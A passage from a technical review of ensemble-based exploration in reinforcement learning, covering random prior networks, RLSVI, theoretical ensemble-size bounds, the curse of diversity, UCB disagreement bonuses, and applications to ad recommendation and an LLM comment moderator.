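*Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) uses Deep Sea to argue for a method with no ensemble or neural network. The agent mostly follows its current plan. Occasionally it considers a different action, which it takes only if the expected improvement, multiplied by how unlikely the action is under the plan, exceeds a set threshold. This method matched or beat exact posterior sampling at all tested sizes, while epsilon-greedy deteriorated rapidly. The agent makes these choices one step at a time, so Deep Sea does not strictly require one random draw per episode. Because the agent plans with a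 learned model of the whole grid, what it learns about a distant cell can affect its choices near the start.

Because Deep Sea is so simple, a method that solves it may not work on other tasks. Treating every unvisited cell as valuable can solve Deep Sea, but it may be impractical where there are too many states to visit or harmful where mistakes have serious consequences. The task's simplicity is less of a reason to discount a failure, because adding random transitions or unclear observations would usually make exploration harder.

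But the scrambling also removes regularities that many real tasks have. Deep Sea has no simple rule like the one parameter noise can find by chance in Mountain Car. A method that fails on Deep Sea may still explore well in tasks where similar states call for similar actions. This may partly explain why NoisyNet does better on Atari than its Deep Sea results would suggest.

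## Random prior networks: giving an ensemble a reason to explore before any reward

On Deep Sea, the plain bootstrap gives the agent no reliable reason to visit new cells before it has found the reward. In 2018, Osband and colleagues gave each member a second network whose random weights never change. The output of member k becomes

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

Here f_k is an ordinary trainable network, p_k is the fixed random prior network, and the prior scale β sets how much p_k contributes. Training adjusts f_k so that the sum f_k + βp_k fits the data. Suppose βp_k is 0.8 for an action that always earns nothing and ends the episode. After enough trials, f_k learns to output about −0.8 for that action, which cancels the prior. For an action the agent has never tried, no data train f_k to cancel the prior, so much of the random value remains, and it differs between ensemble members.

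### How the agent uses the priors

The agent still follows one member per episode, as in Bootstrapped DQN. Before training, it gives each member a trainable network and a fixed one, with separate random weights. It then trains f_k to bring Q_k(s, a) closer to

r + γ max Q_k⁻(s′, a′), where Q_k⁻ = f_k⁻ + βp_k

The prior is part of both the value estimate and the training target, so a high prior value for an unvisited state can propagate back to the start state.

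As before, the agent only needs one member to overrate the next untried action. Priors centred on zero can produce such a member because the agent acts on the highest estimated value. In simulations by Vashishtha, the higher of two draws from a standard normal distribution averaged 0.56, and the highest of 20 averaged 1.87. If the priors behave like independent normal draws, the most optimistic member of a 20-member ensemble will typically overrate an untried action by almost two standard deviations.

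Vashishtha also tested random priors in the regression with data in a ring and none in the middle. Uncertainty in the middle was 0.54 with priors and 0.29 for an ordinary ensemble. The priors also gave higher uncertainty on the data, at 0.14 against 0.06, perhaps because the trained networks had not fully cancelled them.

### Why a noisy regression gives an exact Bayesian sample

Training each ensemble member on noisy data around its own random prior draw keeps the members different. Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, this training also produces an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior.

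In the simplest case, an agent estimates the average reward θ of a single action. Before any trials, its belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observed reward equals θ plus normal noise, also with variance 1. After n rewards y₁ to y_n, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with mean Σy_i/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1).

The agent can sample from this posterior without computing it. It draws a value θ̃ from the prior, adds fresh normal noise with variance 1 to each reward to get ỹ_i, and finds the θ that minimises

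Σ(ỹ_i − θ)² + (θ − θ̃)²

The solution is

θ = (Σỹ_i + θ̃) / (n + 1)

The n noise terms and the prior draw are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum is divided by n + 1, so θ has mean Σy_i/(n + 1) and variance (n + 1)/(n + 1)², or 1/(n + 1), matching the posterior mean and variance.

Suppose three trials of an action have all returned zero reward. The prior draw is 1.6, and the perturbed rewards are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2, which sum to zero. The estimate is then 1.6/4 = 0.4, so the action still looks promising in this sample. Over many draws, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas a plain bootstrap of three zeros would always return zero.

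In the version with a fixed prior, the agent keeps θ̃ = 1.6 and trains a correction to it, penalizing the square of the correction. The best correction is −1.2, so the sum is again 0.4. In a linear model, pulling the weight towards a random starting value is equivalent to adding a penalized correction to a fixed random value.

An exact sample needs noise on the rewards as well as the prior draw. Without the noise, the estimate would be θ̃/4, with a standard deviation of only 0.25. For the deep version, Osband and colleagues used the bootstrap instead of Gaussian noise because resampling adds more variation in states where the rewards vary more. Outcomes in Deep Sea are deterministic, so there is no such variation for resampling to reflect, and most of the disagreement has to come from the priors.

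### RLSVI and its regret bound

The ensemble with priors is a neural version of randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which Osband, Van Roy and Wen developed for linear value estimates. Before each episode, RLSVI works backwards from the last step, running a noisy regression of the kind described above at each step. The regression target is the reward plus the value just sampled for the next state. The agent follows the resulting Q-values for the whole episode, so it acts on a consistent plan based on one random draw.

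For a table of states with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues give the bound on RLSVI's expected regret after T steps as being of the order

√(|S| |A| T)

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and the expression omits logarithmic factors. The average regret per step is therefore at most of the order √(|S||A|/T), which falls towards zero as T grows. The bound becomes informative roughly when the agent has taken more steps than there are state-action pairs. A 50-row Deep Sea grid has 2,550 such pairs. An Atari game has far more possible screens than an agent could ever visit, so a bound that depends on the number of states is not useful there.

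The bound also does not apply to neural networks or bootstrap noise. It does not cover a fixed ensemble either, because RLSVI draws fresh noise before every episode, while an ensemble draws K priors once and keeps them. Osband and colleagues present the theory as a sanity check in simple settings and rely on experiments beyond them.

### Cubic growth on Deep Sea

In the 2018 comparison on Deep Sea, the number of episodes the ensemble with random priors needed to learn grew roughly as N³, where N is the number of rows in the grid. At that rate, going from 20 rows to 40 would take about eight times as many episodes, whereas a random agent would need about a million times as many on average to find the reward. The exponent comes from the slope of a plot with five seeds per size, but it agrees with the growth predicted by a regret bound for tabular problems.

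Osband and colleagues also tested a penalty that pulls each ensemble member's weights towards their random starting values. In a linear model this is equivalent to adding a random prior network, but in deep networks the penalty gave little or no benefit at any strength they tried.

Their explanation is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so many different sets of weights produce similar Q-values. A small change in the weights can also flatten the predictions for unvisited states, so keeping the weights near their starting point does not keep the predictions diverse. Starting weights also affect how well gradient descent works, and those that suit training may not make a good prior. A separate prior network acts directly on the output, so the trainable network's starting weights can be chosen to suit training. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments show only that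 the additive version works better.

### Sparse cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

Osband and colleagues also tested random priors on a task with continuous inputs. In their version of cartpole, a pole hangs down from a cart, and the agent must swing it up by moving the cart. The agent earns 1 per step only while the pole is within about 18 degrees of vertical, the cart is near the centre, and both are moving slowly. Each step on which it moves the cart subtracts 0.1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that moves on every step without earning a reward scores −100, compared with 0 for an agent that never moves.

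Only the ensemble with priors learned to balance the pole. Epsilon-greedy DQN, the bootstrap without priors and D4PG (then a leading algorithm for continuous control) never earned any positive reward. The comparison did not include Plappert and colleagues' parameter noise, which had solved a related swing-up task. The result still shows that random priors can work when the agent must generalise between similar states, which Deep Sea does not test.

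In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learns from the screen, and hundreds of steps can separate rewards even under perfect play. Osband and colleagues compared ensembles at several prior scales with a strong DQN that used double Q-learning, prioritised replay and the Dueling network. The ensemble members shared their convolutional layers to save computation. The paper reports learning curves averaged over three seeds but gives no final scores in the text. Osband and colleagues concluded that the prior "qualitatively changes behavior" and can be critical to exploration. This evidence is weaker than the cartpole results because it comes from one game and doesn't compare the ensembles with exploration bonuses.

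### Too little prior, or too much

Random priors can still fail to produce exploration if the prior scale, β, is too small. On sparse cartpole, agents with a small β soon settled on leaving the cart still and earned zero. If swinging the pole up takes 100 moves, the agent loses 10 in reward along the way, so an ensemble member whose prior predicts less than that has no incentive to try.

Agents with a large prior scale learned slowly because the trained networks took longer to cancel their priors. Osband and colleagues expected these agents to succeed eventually but did not show this. They saw the same pattern on Deep Sea, where the best scale was 10, although no policy can earn more than 0.99.

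Wahab and colleagues offer an explanation for the slow learning. Rearranging the Bellman update shows that f_k in effect trains on the reward

r + β [ γ p_k(s′, a′) − p_k(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is random and unrelated to the task. For a fixed policy, these extra terms cancel along a path, so f_k can converge to the true value minus βp_k, which makes the member's total output correct. Until then, the trainable network has to fit the extra variation. The variance of the random term is proportional to β², so raising β from 1 to 10 multiplies it by 100. Wahab and colleagues suggest that this could make training harder and more sensitive to high learning rates.

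They tuned the ensemble on four tasks, trying 1, 2, 8 and 20 members with prior scales of 1, 3 and 10. The best combination differed for every task:

| Task | Members | Prior scale |
|---|---|---|
| River Swim | 8 | 10 |
| Puddle World | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse Mountain Car | 20 | 1 |
| Deep Sea | 20 | 10 |

Reward size does not explain these differences. Mountain Car and Deep Sea both offer a single reward of 1, yet their best scales differed by a factor of ten. One likely reason is that optimism has to last much longer in Deep Sea.

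### How many members does an ensemble need?

RLSVI draws again each episode, so it can recover from an unlucky draw, but an ensemble keeps the same K priors throughout. If every member starts with a low value for an untried action, the agent may never try it.

A rough calculation for Deep Sea assumes that each prior gives the untried move to the right a positive value with probability one half, independently in each cell. With K members, the chance that no prior gives the move a positive value in a given cell is 2^−K. On a 50-row grid, the chance that this happens in at least one of the 50 cells on the rewarded path is about 80% with five members, 5% with ten and 0.005% with 20. The calculation ignores what the trained networks predict for unvisited cells, but it fits the bsuite results, where the benefit of extra members levelled off at about ten.

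Proofs about ensemble size mostly concern linear bandits, where an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) studied an agent that trains its ensemble members with the noisy regression described above and follows a randomly chosen member at each decision. If the actions were fixed in advance, every member would be an independent draw from the posterior. But the agent chooses actions by following its members, so the noise in one member affects which data all the others receive.

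Lu and Van Roy concluded that the number of ensemble members need only grow with the logarithm of the number of decisions. Osband and colleagues cited this result in support of small ensembles, but Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári list its proof as incorrect in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026). Even if the theorem held, it would not justify a small ensemble. With 100 actions, a million decisions and an allowed extra loss per decision of 10% of the gap between the best and worst actions, its condition requires about 1.07 million members, which is more than one per decision.

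*An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) proved a bound on regret averaged over the prior, but the bound matches Thompson sampling's only once the number of members reaches KT/d, where K is now the number of actions. When there are more actions than features, that is again more than one member per decision. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave the first useful guarantee, with an ensemble of the order of d log T members. Its agent also flipped a coin at each decision to either add or subtract the selected member's random perturbation. Regret was of the order of (d log T)^(5/2) √T, worse than Thompson sampling by a factor of about d. The 2026 analysis by Janz and colleagues removed both the coin flip and the gap in regret.

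They also proved that an ensemble can be too small to learn. If it has d/2 members or fewer, there are problems in which the agent has at least a one-half probability of losing at least a quarter of a unit of reward per decision forever. The case of two features and one member shows why. Suppose each action is a point in a disc. The member's initial random weights point in some direction, so the agent's first action lies on the line in that direction through the disc's center. The data from that action, and any noise added to them, change the estimate only along the same line, so the agent never learns about the perpendicular direction.

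Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduced the sufficient ensemble size by redrawing the members' perturbations whenever the agent's information in some direction has more than doubled since the last redraw. The agent keeps all its data when it redraws. Redrawing brings the ensemble closer to RLSVI, which redraws its noise before every episode. In experiments, the method had regret comparable to other randomised algorithms with substantially fewer members.

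The table applies the bounds to a problem with 10 features, 100 actions and a million decisions, ignoring constant factors.

| Analysis | Order of ensemble size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* | KT/d | 10,000,000 |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | d log T | 138 |
| Janz and colleagues | d log T | 138 |
| Hwang and Oh | d log d + d log log T | 49 |

The theorem of Janz and colleagues requires at least 2,000 d log(T/δ) ensemble members for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − 4δ. With δ at 0.01, the constant of 2,000 brings the requirement for the example to about 370,000 members. The proofs therefore show how the required size grows, but an engineer can't use them to choose between ten members and 20. They also don't cover neural networks or actions with delayed consequences.

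### One network instead of twenty

Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation, so Osband and colleagues asked whether a single network could replace it. A hypermodel takes a random vector as input and outputs the weights of a Q-network. Each vector defines a different ensemble member, so the agent can draw a new vector each episode instead of choosing from a fixed list. HyperAgent applies this idea to deep Q-learning.

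Epistemic neural networks are a broader class that includes any network with a random index as an extra input. One kind, the epinet, attaches a small network to an ordinary large one. The small network depends on the index, and part of it is a fixed random prior. Wahab and colleagues report that epinets can match the ensemble with priors using much less computation, but say they are arguably even harder to implement.

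Langevin methods add random noise to each gradient step, so a single network's weights move among values that fit the data well. One such method did well on the 100-state chain, but the actions there were not scrambled, so the result does not show how it would perform on Deep Sea. Vashishtha argues that such sampling methods scale poorly when an agent must learn as it acts.

Wahab and colleagues use several random networks for their exploration bonus but update only one of them at each step, alongside the main Q-network. Training therefore takes about twice as much computation as double DQN, regardless of the number of random networks. With a linear model and no rewards, one random network was enough to visit every cell of a Deep Sea grid. With neural networks and rewards, only the version with 20 random networks worked on every grid size they tested.

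### The Dirichlet-process method and the ensemble

In October 2026, Vashishtha replaced the ensemble with a single network that the agent retrains between episodes on a mixture of real and artificial steps. The random weights for the mixture come from a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over data distributions, which gives the method its name. On Deep Sea, the agent draws 50 artificial steps and makes ten updates before each 20-step episode, then keeps the network fixed until the episode ends.

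The average weight of the artificial steps is 4/(4 + n), where n measures how much the agent has learned. If n counted every real step, it would reach 20,000 after 1,000 episodes, and the artificial steps would weigh only 0.02%. The agent would then stop exploring whether or not it had found the reward. Vashishtha instead increases n according to the size of the prediction errors, so thousands of predictable failures add little to n.

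The agent first found the reward at N = 20 after about 397 episodes. The table compares the method with a 20-member ensemble with random priors:

| Measure | 20-member ensemble | Dirichlet-process method |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to solve N = 20 | 5,210 | 602 |
| Stored parameters at N = 20 | 486,120 | 16,204 |
| Time per step at N = 20 | 1.05 ms | 0.43 ms |
| Total computing time at N = 20 | 103 s | 5.2 s |
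| Episodes to solve N = 50 | More than 20,000 | 1,925 |

Needing fewer episodes cuts computing time by a factor of about nine, and faster steps cut it by a further factor of about 2.4. The ensemble stores 60 networks because each of its 20 members has a trainable network, a prior network and a target network. On grids with N = 10 to 50 rows, the new method's learning time grew roughly as N^1.45.

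The ensemble may do better than this comparison suggests. In bsuite, an ensemble with priors learned grids of up to 50 rows within 10,000 episodes. Part of the difference may come from the definition of success. Vashishtha required an average return above 0.9 over 20 consecutive episodes, which is much harder to meet than bsuite's regret threshold.

The new method also depended on its optimistic artificial rewards. When Vashishtha drew them from a normal distribution centred on zero, the agent never found the reward at N = 20. When each artificial reward was the highest of ten normal draws, the agent succeeded again, in about 612 episodes. Random prior networks are centred on zero too, yet they solve the task, so some of the new method's lead probably comes from its optimism rather than its way of representing uncertainty.

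On a ten-state chain with a small distracting reward, the new method's regret was 153, against 681 for the ensemble. But the artificial rewards there strongly favoured the correct action, averaging 1 for it and 0 for the other. Mountain Car is a fairer test because the artificial rewards did not favour any action. The new method solved it in about 17 episodes and a 20-head Bootstrapped DQN in about 15, a difference well within the variation between runs. For 100 episodes of training, the new method's single network took 12.4 seconds and the ensemble took 47.1.

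## When ensemble members learn from each other's data

Because the members of Bootstrapped DQN take turns acting but share all their experience, each of K members generates only about 1/K of the data it trains on. In a ten-member ensemble, about 90% of each member's data comes from other members' behaviour, which can make each member play worse than a single agent trained alone.

### One member against one agent

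Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) measured this drawback in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. They trained Bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five seeds per game. They also trained an ensemble version of SAC on four continuous-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, for a million steps with 30 seeds. Each ensemble had ten members with separate networks. They compared the ensembles with single agents, double DQN and ordinary SAC, which had as much experience as the whole ensemble and a network the size of one member's.

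Lin and colleagues tested each trained ensemble in two ways. In the first, a randomly drawn member played a whole episode, as in training. In the second, all ten members chose every action together, by majority vote in Atari and by averaging their actions in MuJoCo.

A randomly drawn member did worse than the single agent in most of the Atari games and in three of the four MuJoCo tasks. Voting improved the scores in almost all the games and often, but not always, made up for the members' weakness. In most games where the vote beat double DQN, the members themselves did significantly worse than double DQN. The ensemble's advantage in those games therefore came mostly from voting, which has little to do with exploration. Earlier papers often reported only the combined score, so the members' weakness went unnoticed.

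### Tracing the gap to other members' data

Suppose a member overrates an action in some state. When it is that member's turn to act, it tries the action, and the disappointing result corrects the estimate. Members that don't share the error have little reason to try the action, so the error can persist until the member's next turn, ten episodes later on average. Even then, a training batch of 32 steps contains only about three that the member collected itself.

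Lin and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning is enough to explain the gap. They trained two double DQN agents on identical batches from one buffer. An "active" agent acted in 90% of episodes and a "passive" agent in the other 10%. The passive agent is in the same position as one member of a ten-member ensemble whose other nine members are identical.

The passive agent did significantly worse than the active one, although both learned from the same data. The gap was about as large as the one between double DQN and a single member of Bootstrapped DQN, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. Giving the passive agent a larger share of the episodes brought its performance closer to the active agent's.

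Members of Bootstrapped DQN outperformed the passive agent, even though they learned from nine different policies instead of one. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider range of states in the ensemble's data was highly beneficial. In most Atari games, that benefit was too small to offset the harm of learning from other members' data. It should outweigh the harm on Deep Sea, where a single agent without deep exploration never finds the reward, so a member that learns from another's discovery is far better off even if it learns slowly.

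### Which remedies worked

Lin and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap, mostly on four Atari games.

| Change | Individual members | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger replay buffer | Gap shrank in two MuJoCo tasks, but largely remained in Atari | Beat double DQN in three of four Atari games with a buffer four times as large |
| Fewer members | Improved | Gained less from voting |
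| More shared layers | Improved | Gained less from voting |
| More of each member's own data in its batches | Gap remained | No remedy |
| New member at every step | Gap remained | No remedy |
| Learning each other's Q-values as an extra task | Improved | Improved |

Members did not benefit from training on more of their own data. Half the time, each member trained only on steps it had generated itself, which raised the average share of self-generated data from 10% to about 55%. This repeats the same small set of episodes without letting the member test any more of its own mistakes. Drawing a new member at every step also leaves each member with a tenth of the data.

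The last remedy in the table is cross-ensemble representation learning, or CERL. Lin and colleagues suspected that sharing layers helps partly because the shared layers must learn features that suit several value functions. CERL provides this benefit while keeping the networks separate. Each member's network gets an extra set of outputs for every other member, and trains the set for member j towards

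r + γ Q_j⁻(s′, a_j′)

Here a_j′ is the action member j would take in the next state, and Q_j⁻ is member j's own target network. The extra outputs are used only to shape the features that the member's own Q-values depend on, never to choose actions.

With a buffer of 200,000 steps, CERL cut the gap between ordinary SAC and an individual ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points to about 500 in Humanoid, where a simulated body learns to walk. CERL had the best combined scores in both Atari and MuJoCo. In Atari, sharing three layers improved individual members but not the ensemble's vote, and adding CERL to an ensemble that already shared those layers made almost no difference. Adding as many parameters as CERL does, but without its extra task, did not help.

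### Members that become alike

An ensemble can also lose the disagreement it needs. Lin and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of the members' votes, which is zero when all ten members choose the same action and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two. Both the entropy and the advantage of voting fell when the researchers used fewer members or had them share more layers.

*Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) tracked how similar an agent's two networks were as it learned Catcher, a simple video game, over about 3,000 episodes. Sheikh and Bölöni compared the networks' internal activations every 500 episodes. The networks were relatively dissimilar at episodes 500 and 2,000, when returns were high, and most similar at episodes 1,000 and 3,000, when returns were lowest.

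This is a correlation in one training run, and the ensemble was designed to reduce overestimation. Both networks also trained towards the lower of their two estimates, and sharing a target makes them more alike. Bootstrapped DQN's separate targets don't have this effect. Still, rewarding the networks for having weights of different overall size improved results. In the game Pixelcopter, the best versions started more slowly but reached at least twice the return of the other methods.

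Agreement between ensemble members is a problem for exploration only if it comes too early, since draws in Thompson sampling should agree about actions the agent has tried many times. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors with Noise*, instead treat agreement in familiar states as a defect. They argue that heads with a shared trunk and shared data become almost the same, and that fixed random priors preserve differences only in rarely visited states. To counter this, they add fresh Gaussian noise to each head's training target at every update.

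On ten Atari games, the noise clearly lowered scores only in Amidar and raised them in most of the others, but these comparisons used one training run per game. Zero-mean noise also largely averages out over many updates, so it does not give a head a lasting preference for an untried action, as a fixed prior can. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Bootstrapped DQNs*, Knyazhitskiy (2025) reports failing to reproduce the results.

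Knyazhitskiy's thesis measured how early agreement limits exploration on Deep Sea. The ensembles had 1 to 40 members with separate networks and shared data, and each setting had 32 runs of up to 50,000 episodes. The chance of ever finding the reward on a grid with n rows roughly followed

1 − (1 − ψⁿ)^K

The constant ψ was 0.80 for plain ensembles and 0.87 for ensembles with random priors. On a 20-row grid, the formula gives ten members with priors a 47% chance, compared with 37% for 40 members without priors. Knyazhitskiy attributes the difference to priors keeping the members diverse.

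The formula treats members as independent attempts, but they are not independent because they train on the same data. It overestimates how well large ensembles do on hard grids. With 32 members and 32 or more rows, it predicted a substantial chance of success, but none of 128 runs found the reward. The constants also depend on the training setup, as shown by bsuite's ensemble with priors, which had learned grids of up to 50 rows.

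Sharing a Q-network can remove diversity completely in some newer algorithms. In *Can K Heads Explore Better Than One in Online Reinforcement Learning?*, Jha, Kar and colleagues studied policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. If several such policies share one Q-network, it weights their training examples identically, and the policies collapse into a single function. Bootstrap masks cannot prevent this, but giving each policy its own Q-network does.

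### A bonus for disagreement

Instead of drawing a member, an agent can treat disagreement between members as a reason to try an action. Chen and colleagues introduced this for deep Q-ensembles in 2017, alongside the voting agent they tested on Atari. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q_mean(s, a) + λ Q_std(s, a)

These are the mean and standard deviation of the members' Q-values, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The rule is a form of upper confidence bound (UCB), which scores each action near the top of the plausible range for its value.

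Suppose all ten members value a familiar action at 0.1, while nine value an untried action at 0 and one values it at 0.5. The untried action has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so with λ at 1 it scores 0.20 and the agent tries it immediately. An agent that draws one member per episode would try it in only one episode out of ten. With λ at 0.3, the untried action scores 0.095 and the agent keeps to the familiar one.

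The bonus can support deep exploration without a random draw, provided that each member learns from its own targets, as in Bootstrapped DQN.

*SUNRISE* (Lee, Laskin and colleagues, 2020) extended the rule to continuous actions, where an agent can't compare every action. Each of five policies proposes an action, and the agent takes the one with the highest UCB score. SUNRISE also gives less weight to training steps whose targets the members disagree about. After 200,000 steps, it averaged 1,502 on Ant, compared with SAC's 980, and 2,643 on Hopper, compared with SAC's 1,781. On Atari, with 100,000 interactions, its average score over three runs was higher than Rainbow's in 23 of 26 games.

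These gains come from several changes combined, but an ablation on a sparse-reward cartpole task showed that the UCB rule itself made learning significantly faster. However, in *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) found that a strategy based on posterior sampling explored better in MuJoCo than the full combination of approximate UCB and weighted training steps. They also found that the critics' initial weights play the major role in this kind of exploration.

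In *Value of Information-Enhanced Exploration in Bootstrapped DQN* (Plataniotis, Akasiadis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), the agent still follows one randomly drawn head per episode, but adds a bonus for disagreement that could change which action looks best. A head contributes to the bonus if it values another action above the ensemble's average for the best action, or values the best action below the average for the second-best. In the example above, the optimistic head contributes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the other nine contribute nothing, so the average bonus is 0.04. Those nine heads would still choose the familiar action, so this bonus is more cautious than UCB with λ = 1.

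The method raised Bootstrapped DQN's best human-normalised scores by 9.38% across the Atari games tested, and made the heads' policies more diverse in most cases. Plataniotis and colleagues also observed that diversity increased early in training, rather than falling steadily from the start.

A UCB bonus probably reduces the curse of diversity. All members influence every action, and the finished agent usually acts on their average, so the training data come from behaviour close to the finished agent's. Lin and colleagues left such methods for future work, so their experiments don't settle the question. The bonus doesn't stop members from becoming alike. If they all make the same prediction, the standard deviation is zero, so the bonus disappears and the agent acts greedily.

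The bonus used by Wahab and colleagues avoids both dependencies, because it measures errors in predicting fixed random networks and only one Q-network learns the task. But the bonus can still fade too soon. When the researchers trained the predictors by ordinary supervised learning, without passing errors back from later states, the agent visited fewer Deep Sea cells.

### Diversity with and without borrowed data

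Recent work on policy ensembles supports the distinction between behaving differently and learning from others' data. *SAPG* (2024) trains a lead policy alongside several followers that collect extra data for it. The lead policy uses only as much of the followers' data as it has of its own. When it used all of their data, it did significantly worse on two tasks with simulated robot hands and slightly worse on two others.

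*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits how far the policies can differ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. This method learned faster than SAPG and reached better final results on several tasks, including difficult hand manipulation. The followers spread out around the lead policy, so their data were varied but still useful to it.

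Pushing policies apart can work well when they don't depend on each other's data. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on PPO, an algorithm that normally learns from its current policy's actions. Eight policies trained for 10 million steps each on four Atari games, with a term that pushed them apart. Their average scores were close to or above those of eight independently trained policies. In Seaquest, every independent policy patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five seeds, the best repelled policy worked just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. The method needs more experience, with the eight policies using 80 million steps in total.

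### Computing time and memory

An ensemble's training time depends heavily on the size of its networks and on how its members compute their targets. The table gives training time relative to one ordinary agent.

| Ensemble | Relative training time |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN, ten members sharing three layers | 1.5 |
| Bootstrapped DQN, ten separate networks | 1.75 |
| Ensemble SAC, ten members | 2.5 |
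| Ensemble SAC with CERL, ten members | 2.6 |
| MeanQ-BBF, five large networks | 8.11 |

The first four figures come from Lin and colleagues, who updated all the members in parallel. Training ten small networks takes much less than ten times as long as training one, because a graphics processor can train them side by side and the game runs only once. Memory use still grows almost tenfold, even if the members share their three convolutional layers, because those layers hold less than 5% of the weights in the standard Atari network.

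*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) introduces MeanQ-BBF, which uses five copies of BBF, a large Atari agent designed to learn from little data. It averages their Q-values both to choose actions and to compute training targets. Computing each member's targets requires estimates from all five members, so the number of target calculations grows with the square of the ensemble size.

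On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps each, MeanQ-BBF scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is human performance, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF. The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration, and the shared average target removes the separate optimism that Bootstrapped DQN relies on, so the gain comes from steadier value estimates. Widening a single BBF to about 210 million parameters, slightly more than the ensemble's 195 million, lowered its score to 0.72 and made training take 14 times as long.

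## Uses in recommendation and language-model training

Choosing an advertisement for a web page, or an answer to show to a human rater, is a bandit problem, so it tests uncertainty estimates more than persistence. Training a language model to write long solutions is closer to Deep Sea, because the model may generate a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) before it receives a reward.

### Advertising on Twitter

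A system that always shows the ads with the highest predicted click rates may never correct a low first estimate for a new ad. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (Guo, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) compared dropout and bootstrapped ensembles as remedies, first in a simulation and then on Twitter.

The simulation used a data set in which 120 people had rated 300 ads, so every person's response to every ad was known. The agent showed each person seven ads and retrained after every 20 people. It ranked ads either by Thompson sampling or by a UCB rule, which used the second-highest of ten sampled click rates. The table shows how many more clicks each method got than random choice.

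| Method | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Ten networks, different data | 94.8% | 139.0% |
| Ten networks, same data | – | 128.0% |
| Ten heads, different data | – | 112.8% |
| Ten heads, same data | – | 96.3% |

A greedy network earned 91.8% more clicks than random choice. Thompson sampling, with either dropout or the ensemble, earned only about 1.5% more clicks than the greedy network, while the best ensemble with UCB earned about 25% more. Using separate networks and training them on different data both seem to have helped, although varying the data with masks had made no difference on Atari. The data set is small, and the paper gives one figure per method without a margin of error.

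Running ten networks for every ad would have taken too much computation on the live site, so Guo and colleagues built a hybrid with dropout only in the second-to-last layer. The lower layers run once, and the system then applies many dropout masks in parallel. In the simulation, the hybrid at first did worse than the greedy network. Its result fell to 60.5% with an intermediate amount of advance training and rose to 128.7% with much more, so the improvement may not be reliable.

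In the live test, the hybrid and Twitter's existing greedy system each handled 2% of traffic for two weeks, and each learned from the ads it served. The hybrid showed 2% more ads, but revenue stayed flat and no product measure directly improved. However, the hybrid became better at predicting clicks. On a separate set of randomly served ads, it scored 68.4% for ranking clicked ads above the rest, compared with 67.1% for the greedy system.

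This gain probably came from exploration, through the ads the hybrid selected. Guo and colleagues switched dropout off for the measurement, and the hybrid's network had done no better than the existing one when both were trained on the same logged data. In an earlier live test, epsilon-greedy had doubled the rate at which users dismissed ads or reacted badly to them, but the hybrid caused no such increase.

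Later recommendation research has moved towards epistemic neural networks, which need less computation than full ensembles. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) combines one with Thompson sampling and reports much better scaling than other neural bandit methods. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) uses an epinet for exploration and argues against dropout on the grounds that the spread of its predictions reflects randomness in outcomes, not a lack of data.

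### Dropout in a comment moderator

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, tested dropout sampling on a language model that decides whether to publish comments. They replaced the last layer of the small, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with one that predicts the reward for each action. Publishing a harmless comment gives a reward of 1, publishing a toxic one gives −0.5, and withholding any comment gives 0.5.

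If a comment is toxic with probability p, publishing it earns 1 − 1.5p on average, while withholding it always earns 0.5, so the agent should publish when p is below one third. In the main data set, about 36% of comments are toxic, so publishing all of them would earn about 0.46 per comment, slightly less than withholding them all. An agent that cannot yet tell comments apart may therefore stop publishing, after which it always receives 0.5 and learns nothing about which comments are toxic.

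The dropout agent drew a new dropout mask for each comment. Because it generated no text, the choice between one mask per answer and one per token did not arise. Averaged over 20 runs of 100 rounds, with 32 comments per round, its regret was lower than a greedy agent's on two of four data sets and about the same on the other two.

The two agents differed only in whether dropout stayed on while they acted, so the comparison separates exploration from the effects of dropout in training, which was not possible in the benchmark of Riquelme and colleagues. The comparison does not show that dropout identified the uncertain comments, because publishing a few comments at random might have helped as much, and Felicioni and colleagues did not include an epsilon-greedy agent. They kept the dropout rate at 0.1, the rate from GPT-2's original training, and suggest that tuning it might help.

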